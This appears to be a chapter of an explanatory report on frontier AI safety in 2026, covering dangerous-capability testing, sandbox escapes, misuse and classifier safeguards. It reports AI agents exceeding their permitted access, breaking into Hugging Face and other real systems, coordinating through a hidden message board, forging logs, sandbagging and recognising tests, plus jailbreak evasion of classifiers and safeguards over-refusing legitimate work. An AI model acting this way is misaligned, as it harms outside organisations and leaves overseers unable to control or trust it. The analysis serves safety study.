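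OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and set out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

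This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not settle whether the model meets the threshold as worded. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use judgment, and it chose the cautious reading. The designation alone doesn't prove restraint, because announcing the most dangerous hacking model yet also advertises it. The delays to Astra's training and release are better evidence, because OpenAI had to give something up to make them.

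OpenAI also judged the safeguards good enough for release. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to use further filters and monitors to deal with what the refusals missed, and to give the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

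### Questions, tasks and trials with people

A question set, such as a few hundred questions on laboratory methods, is the easiest kind of test to run. A program can mark the answers in minutes, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model. But a high score only shows knowledge, and someone who knows how to grow cells may still fail when they try. Questions also leak into training data, and once models answer nearly all of them correctly, the test can no longer show which model is stronger.

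In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. OpenAI's tests with browser flaws were agent tasks. Agent tasks come closer to real danger because the model has to act and recover from its own mistakes. But they are harder to build, and a task that runs safely on a test computer may lack what makes a real attack difficult, such as an alert defender.

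To measure how much a model helps a person, a developer needs a trial with people. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group access to an AI model, and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in building a virus from genetic material. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

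The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success would have made the groups almost equal. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore found no benefit, but the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. Pooling the separate tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which also includes both harm and substantial help.

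A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. It would also take months, and developers replace their models almost as fast. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result offers some reassurance about those models but very little about the ones on sale by the time Astra appeared.

### What 300 clean runs can show

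Other tests check whether a model does things it should never do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A result of zero is stronger evidence the more times the developer ran the test.

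Suppose an agent behaves well in all of 300 independent runs. If *p* is its true chance of failing in one run, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value still allowed therefore satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The agent may still fail about 1% of the time. At that rate, if customers put 30,000 copies of it in similar situations, about 300 would fail. The true number might be zero, but the developer cannot confirm that from the test.

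As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3 ÷ *n*. The developer needs 30,000 clean runs to bring that rate down to one in 10,000, and three of the customers' 30,000 agents could still fail. Bringing it down to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 situations repeated 10 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the developer has only 30 independent observations. The failure rate could then be nearly 10%. Writing new situations is slow, so a developer can easily report a large number of runs that provide much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

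### Why tests miss dangers

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full ability, a task known as elicitation. Testers can let the model think for longer, give it better tools, or use a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI does all of these and still treats the result as a lower bound, because users keep finding new methods after release. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually look harmless in a test that allows only one, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

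Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI that speeds up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone outside the leading companies to work harder at using AI this way than those companies do, so it can judge the capability by how much its own progress has accelerated. No such record exists for weapons or hacking, and an attacker may well try harder than the testers did.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The clues can be as simple as an invented company name, suspiciously tidy files, or a forbidden shortcut left in plain view. A model that notices them may behave better than it would with a real customer. It may also "sandbag", or perform below its true ability, so that a dangerous skill goes unrecorded. This can happen without a plan to deceive anyone, because training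 can reward a habit of being careful whenever a situation looks like a test.

Test recognition is a worse problem than a small sample because more runs do not help. If an agent behaves well whenever it sees signs of a test, it will pass 300,000 runs as easily as 300. Astra's clean record in the honeypot tests could mean that OpenAI trained it to respect limits, that it recognised the trap, or both. Testers can make the scene more realistic or search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the task looks artificial, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Google DeepMind has made part of this ability a separate threshold. A model reaches the company's "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level when it understands its setting and can evade basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

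Finally, the tasks may be too short. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, the results show only that its limit is beyond those tasks. The dangers these frameworks cover include attacks that would take human specialists weeks. Longer tasks are expensive to write and run, and METR would need skilled people to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

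### Should the limit be a probability of harm?

Other dangerous industries set limits on the probability of an accident. Aviation regulators want a failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators aim for a reactor to have an accident that seriously damages its core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An AI developer could similarly commit to keeping the chance that its models cause a catastrophe below, say, one in 100,000 a year.

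Such a number would account for things that a capability threshold leaves out. For example, a model poses very different risks with ten trusted users than with a hundred million users, even though its capabilities are the same. A number would also let the public see how much risk it is accepting. In the earlier invented safety-budget example, the developer put about 7% of its $100 billion into safety and accepted a 10% chance of disaster, which it would have found hard to defend in print. If developers promise only "acceptable" risk, two of them can make the same promise while tolerating risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

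The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate the number. Aircraft engineers know how often a pump fails because identical pumps have run for millions of hours, but a frontier developer replaces its product within months, and criminals adapt to its safeguards. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 3 million realistic runs without a failure, none of which the model recognises as a test, and the developer would have to start again with its next model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI sets out to build structured arguments for safety like those of aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that matching their rigour is difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Google DeepMind likewise admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A company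 forced to produce a figure might choose assumptions that make it reassuringly low.

This reply is convincing against using a single number to approve a release, but weaker as a reason for giving no numbers, because a company that calls a risk acceptable has already made a rough guess at its size. The company could publish that guess as a range, with the assumptions behind it, and use the range to decide where to set a capability threshold. Staff would then test for the capability, which they can at least partly measure. If a company thought the yearly chance of disaster from a model was between one in a thousand and one in ten, outsiders would learn a lot even from a range that wide.

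OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes another kind of limit, in which developers would share thresholds based on perplexity and use them alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better predictors have lower values. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance on average has a perplexity of 8. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that monitors could still reliably detect unsafe behaviour from its model's reasoning and actions.

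Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, takes little compute to calculate and does not require anyone to foresee a particular weapon or attack. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they agreed on which text to use and how to count its tokens. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could need very different safeguards.

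## Preventing accidents in training, testing and internal use

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause an accident. To find the limits of what it can do, testers switch off the filters that would block a customer's request, give the model a computer and let it work on one problem for far longer than a customer could. The model may also be unfinished, since developers test versions throughout training, including some they never plan to release. The main protection left is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model can act without affecting real systems.

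Ordinary training can also be dangerous, because a model that gets a high score by bypassing a barrier becomes more likely to do so again. Staff also use new models internally as agents that write code and handle passwords. A developer can therefore have a serious accident with a model it has not released to customers, as at least two developers did in 2026.

### Two theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent accidents in complicated systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means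 that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely hurts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators know what can go wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected such plants to have occasional accidents even if everyone did their job properly. Extra safety devices might not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

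From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that by this reasoning should fail often but hardly ever do. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to habits. Staff constantly look for small errors, several people check the same thing, and in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm tell of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported a tool missing on the flight deck. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

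Perrow's theory predicts that accidents at an AI laboratory will arise from a combination of features that look harmless, some of which the company installed for safety. The remedy would be to simplify the system or slow it down, so that faults are less likely to spread. High-reliability research predicts that accidents will follow warnings that people noticed but did not act on, and that laboratories will have fewer accidents if they reward staff for raising them. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with American nuclear weapons, and mostly supported Perrow's. He found that officials tended to treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked.

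### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

For many tasks, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need standard software packages, so the company kept a store of them on its own machines. Agents could reach this store, and it could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI set it up partly to reduce contact with the internet, according to its technical report on the incident, but the store became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

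On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open, and it tried and failed to get them through the store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but more of them found the notes and began to reply. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw signs of both the messages and the forbidden access.

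On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the store crashed late on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

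Staff rebuilt the store, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the problem did not yet realise that a message board existed or why it mattered. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, and the agents inferred that it might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke in, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board during this period and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

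According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a new alarm about activity inside OpenAI's network led staff to files containing Hugging Face passwords, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

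The agents gained nothing from all this. Most already had the answers they needed to submit, but they had read that the grader would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. METR's investigators had about 1,300 full records of agents' work, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

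### Anthropic's three cases, and others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the network, so the models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access.

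Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. In four runs, it could not reach the invented company it was supposed to attack, but found a real one whose web address matched the invented name. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm, whose passwords the model then used to gain further access. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that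 the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a developer would have to read about 70,000 randomly chosen records to be fairly sure of finding one such failure. Four of the six came from a single test, which makes them even easier to miss. A manual check of a few hundred records would almost certainly have found nothing, so a developer needs software that searches every record.

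Meta and Google also had cases at Irregular. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its systems hacked into places they should not have been. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a complaint in which the state of California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The incident involved the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

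| Incident | Harm began | Scale | Developer knew | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | About 700 agents, 41 servers | 20 July | 20 July; Hugging Face had already found the attack |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April | Six runs; 15 systems ran the malicious package | 24 July | 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three on 30 July |
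| OpenAI's models and the Medicare portal | June | Non-public data | August | 10 September |

In the cases with detailed accounts, the developers were wrong about what their models could reach. OpenAI had cut the direct connection to the internet but left an indirect one, and Anthropic wrongly believed there was no connection. Neither company had checked thoroughly enough to find the connection before a model found it.

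Many of the tasks also had no legitimate solution that the model could find. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two of Anthropic's three cases also began when a model could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere. An agent rewarded for persistence during training will keep trying, and it will explore more of its surroundings the longer it tries.

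Both companies had better protection on their commercial products. OpenAI later found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems in ExploitGym when it used its commercial product's software and instructions. It also says the monitor it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards for customers would have blocked what its models did, and that live monitoring could have revealed the open connection earlier.

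Perrow's theory explains how the OpenAI accident began. A safety measure, a shared password and a few impossible tasks combined in a way nobody had planned. But tight coupling does not explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the accident, which took more than six weeks to develop after the first internal sighting and so left plenty of time to act. The high-reliability researchers explain that failure better, because staff saw the warnings but the organisation did not connect them. Their examples may still make the job look too easy, since an aircraft carrier's crew can practise the same landing for years while an AI developer keeps replacing the model it is trying to contain.

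### A procedure for preventing accidents

Preventing accidents starts with listing everything a model can reach, directly or through other systems. If a sandbox can contact a package store and the store can contact the internet, the list should include the internet. It should also include other agents, since a shared folder is enough for them to communicate. When an outside partner runs the test, both companies should write down what they believe about the network and compare their accounts. This step has failed if the accounts disagree or if a log shows traffic to an unlisted machine.

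Next, the developer removes any access the task does not require. OpenAI's agents shared one password to the store, so any of them could easily read the others' notes. Separate stores would have kept one agent's discovery from reaching the others, which would have loosened what Perrow calls coupling. It is a sign of failure when staff keep an unused permission because removing it might break something.

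Barriers also need to be independent, just as filters and account checks do. If two barriers depend on the same server, an agent that takes over the server can get past both. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day.

Before putting a powerful model in a sandbox, the developer should try to break out of the sandbox, so that the model under evaluation is not the first to find a hole. After another escape in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found flaws that the company had not known about, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Developers should also test the tasks, and either remove those that nobody can solve or give the agent credit for reporting that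 a task seems impossible.

Somebody on duty must then have the authority to stop a run without first proving that it is dangerous. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood fairly accurately what the agents were doing and let them continue. Under its new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected an escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim. Developers should practise stopping runs, as a carrier crew would, and can measure the time between the alarm and the stop.

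Stopping a run over a false alarm might waste a day of expensive computing, and the engineer who stops it may worry about having to justify the decision. The company therefore has to accept unnecessary stops, or staff will learn to wait until they are certain something is wrong.

If a developer has good reason to think its agent has entered someone else's system, it should notify the owner immediately, whatever the law requires. The clearest sign of failure is that the owner finds the intrusion first. An early message can be short, covering when the access happened, what the agent may have taken and which passwords to replace. Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its cases, while OpenAI took at least ten days after learning about the Medicare portal. Ten days is hard to defend when the owner may still have a security hole to fix. The developer may also need to notify a testing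 partner or the maker of a faulty program. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the package store about one of the flaws. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Near misses, in which an agent tries to get past a barrier and fails or gets past it without doing harm, belong in one record that investigators can see. OpenAI had a sighting in late May and an alarm in late June, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not have all the information. The number of incidents makes such a record difficult to keep. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, so a developer has to sort them by what the agent attempted as well as by the damage it did.

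A low incident count may mean that staff have stopped reporting. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public. The larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If that is true, the other laboratories should also have recorded many incidents.

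Finally, the developer changes its practice and checks that the change worked. If the same kind of accident recurs through a different flaw, the developer has fixed the first flaw but not the cause. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found in the package store but left agents with access to the store and the same impossible tasks, and they found another way through within a day or so. It later removed the store from the research sandboxes. The September escape, which followed a configuration error, led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models until 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified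 the fixes.

### Security errors or early loss of control?

Anthropic argues that its own cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its models were told to break into a target and wrongly assured that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. A human tester with the same briefing might have made the same mistake, at least at first. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of incidents, also attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

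A similar argument can be made about the Hugging Face case. The agents used exposed passwords and software flaws, as human intruders do, and everything they did stemmed from the task OpenAI had set. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the accident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. On this view, better security and faster detection would have prevented the accident, even if nobody knew why the model behaved as it did.

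But some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. One reasoned that using a leaked password against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Agents also tried to disguise their records, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors relied on. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *Planned Obsolescence*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

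The Hugging Face incident was a brief loss of control as well as a security failure, because OpenAI's staff could not reliably stop the agents. They could do so once they understood what was happening, and they stopped the hacking tests soon after the alarm on 19 July. But by then the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days without anyone at the company knowing, and staff did not find and shut down the last running version of that family of models until 29 July. Their ability to stop the agents depended on noticing something the company had already missed several times. The incident still falls well short of loss of control in the strict sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

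Anthropic's cases are easier to class as accidents, because the false briefing explains most of what the models did. It does not fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which was at least a mistake that the briefing made more likely.

The classification affects what the developer investigates. A security team can close the route an agent took, but it will not discover whether training made the agent more likely to look for one. OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted area became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for such causes after serious incidents, and to find out whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.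 If it would have, a more secure sandbox solves only part of the problem.

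## Preventing misuse by customers, criminals and thieves

A model that can break into a company by accident can also do so for a customer who asks. A sandbox does not solve this problem, because the developer has to let strangers use the model to sell it. The developer needs to stop the few who mean harm without hindering everyone else, but both groups often ask for the same things.

### What people have used models for

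Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group pretended to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences, and Anthropic's model Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some break-ins succeeded, and that Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect similar attacks.

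Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then state spies, criminal gangs and people acting alone were all running attacks in this way. A French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. An app studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps, and in two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 people who believed the service was entirely human.

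Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is, and they cover only misuse the company detected. The only misuse it found of its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is encouraging, but Anthropic would see the same result if the people misusing those models were better at hiding it.

### Training a model to refuse

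The simplest safeguard is to reward a model during training for refusing dangerous requests. This mostly stops people who ask openly. When an Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine. It refused less consistently when the same user divided the work into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development.

A model can judge misuse only from the information it has. The dating-app studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed that the customers were being deceived. In a few conversations, however, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the problem in its reasoning but still stayed in character.

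Stricter training against misuse also makes a model refuse harmless requests more often. A nurse asking about overdoses and a network engineer checking an employer's systems use much the same words as someone who intends harm.

### Classifiers and the rarity of dangerous requests

Developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers. These can block an exchange even if the main model has agreed to help. The main difficulty for classifiers is that dangerous requests are very rare.

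Suppose customers send a billion requests and one in a million is dangerous, which makes 1,000 dangerous requests. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 950 dangerous requests and misses 50. But 0.1% of the harmless requests is about a million, so the share of its flags that are right is

950 ÷ (950 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.095%

or about one in 1,050. Catching more of the dangerous requests would hardly change this. A classifier that caught all 1,000 would still be right only 0.1% of the time, because nearly all the flags come from the enormous number of harmless requests.

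If the developer banned every customer it flagged, it would ban about a thousand innocent customers for each dangerous one. If staff instead spent two minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or a year for 17 people.

A second check can be slower and more careful, because it runs on only a thousandth of the traffic. If it has the same error rates as the first, it flags about 902 of the 950 dangerous requests and 1,000 of the million harmless ones, so nearly half of the requests it flags are dangerous. However, the two checks together miss about 98 dangerous requests, compared with 50 for the first check alone.

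This calculation is optimistic, because both checks are likely to wrongly flag some of the same harmless requests, as they may with a virologist's question. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it sees, 10,000 harmless requests are still flagged and only about 8% of the flags are right. The second check is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence, such as the customer's identity or the account's other activity.

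### How well classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, a large permanent cost for a company with millions of customers.

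*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the request, since an answer can look innocent by itself. A check called a probe screens every exchange using signals that the main model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it only passes exchanges on and does not refuse them.

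Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make this system and three others answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a weakness as serious if a single trick produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
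|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the latest one adds less than 1%. Refusals fell by less than a comparison with the 2025 figure suggests, because the older design refused 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500,000 refusals in a billion requests. If only 1,000 of the billion requests were dangerous, at most 0.2% of the refusals could be correct.

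The evidence that the latest system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. More reassuringly, nobody in roughly 1,700 hours of trying found a trick that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the paid programme did find such tricks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

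Attackers still get past safeguards, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to keep finding new ways. But an attack can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind to which the older classifiers were vulnerable lowered Claude's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

A classifier also has to be switched on to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run these classifiers on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than strangers to build a weapon, but a developer that tests its classifiers for thousands of hours should also check which conversations they screen.

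### Checking who the customer is

Some requests are dangerous or valuable depending on who makes them. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and Anthropic's classifier let nearly all of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow beneficial work and block harmful work when the user's intent is unclear. It would offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes, after checking users and their institutions.

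Anthropic also bars customers in some countries and can require users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity. These checks make misuse harder, but people get round them. Resellers open accounts under false names and sell access to others. Criminals steal API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model, and their requests then appear to come from the company. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month. Identity checks would not have stopped him, because the keys belonged to real customers, but a sudden change in an account's activity might have exposed him.

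Honest users lose some privacy and convenience. A scientist at a well-known university can probably prove who she is, while a student, a small company or a researcher in a barred country may have no way to qualify. To spot misuse that develops over weeks, a developer also has to keep records of conversations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a major project to change how the company retains data for certain future models. A June 2026 release came with compulsory data retention and new filters. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a review of that release in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that one misplaced measure can badly damage an otherwise thorough safety policy.

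The case for keeping records is strongest where the potential harm is greatest. One reseller gave virologists in barred countries access through a service that kept no data, which hid their questions. A developer could keep records only for models that have crossed a capability threshold, and limit who may read those records and for how long.

### Releasing a model in stages

If a developer doubts its filters, it can begin with a small group of users. OpenAI did this with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, publishing increasingly large versions before the full model that November. According to The Decoder, the harms OpenAI had feared never appeared, likely in part because alternatives were already available. Sceptics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, though it could only write text, whereas the models that developers restricted in 2026 had found and exploited flaws in real software.

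Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Fortune, 2026). In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He also wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in TechTrenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

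OpenAI restricted only the most advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, rather than withholding the whole model. This gives the public more, but it depends on software that can tell forbidden hacking from ordinary programming. A company that withholds a whole model doesn't need such software, because it has no public requests to sort.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This pause is separate from the company's delay in training its next model.

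| Restriction | What the developer withheld | What the public could still use | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | The whole model | Anthropic's weaker models | Months without the strongest tool for research and defence |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 | Advanced hacking abilities | The rest of the model | Refusals of legitimate security work, and some unrelated work |
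| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | New frontier models | Models already on sale | A wait with no fixed end |

The November hold is the hardest to judge from outside. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and that only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The hold may still be costly, but outsiders can't tell how costly, or when it should end, without the classifiers' test results and the standard they failed to meet. The Mythos delay has a clearer record because customers could see that Fable 5 arrived in June with safeguards.

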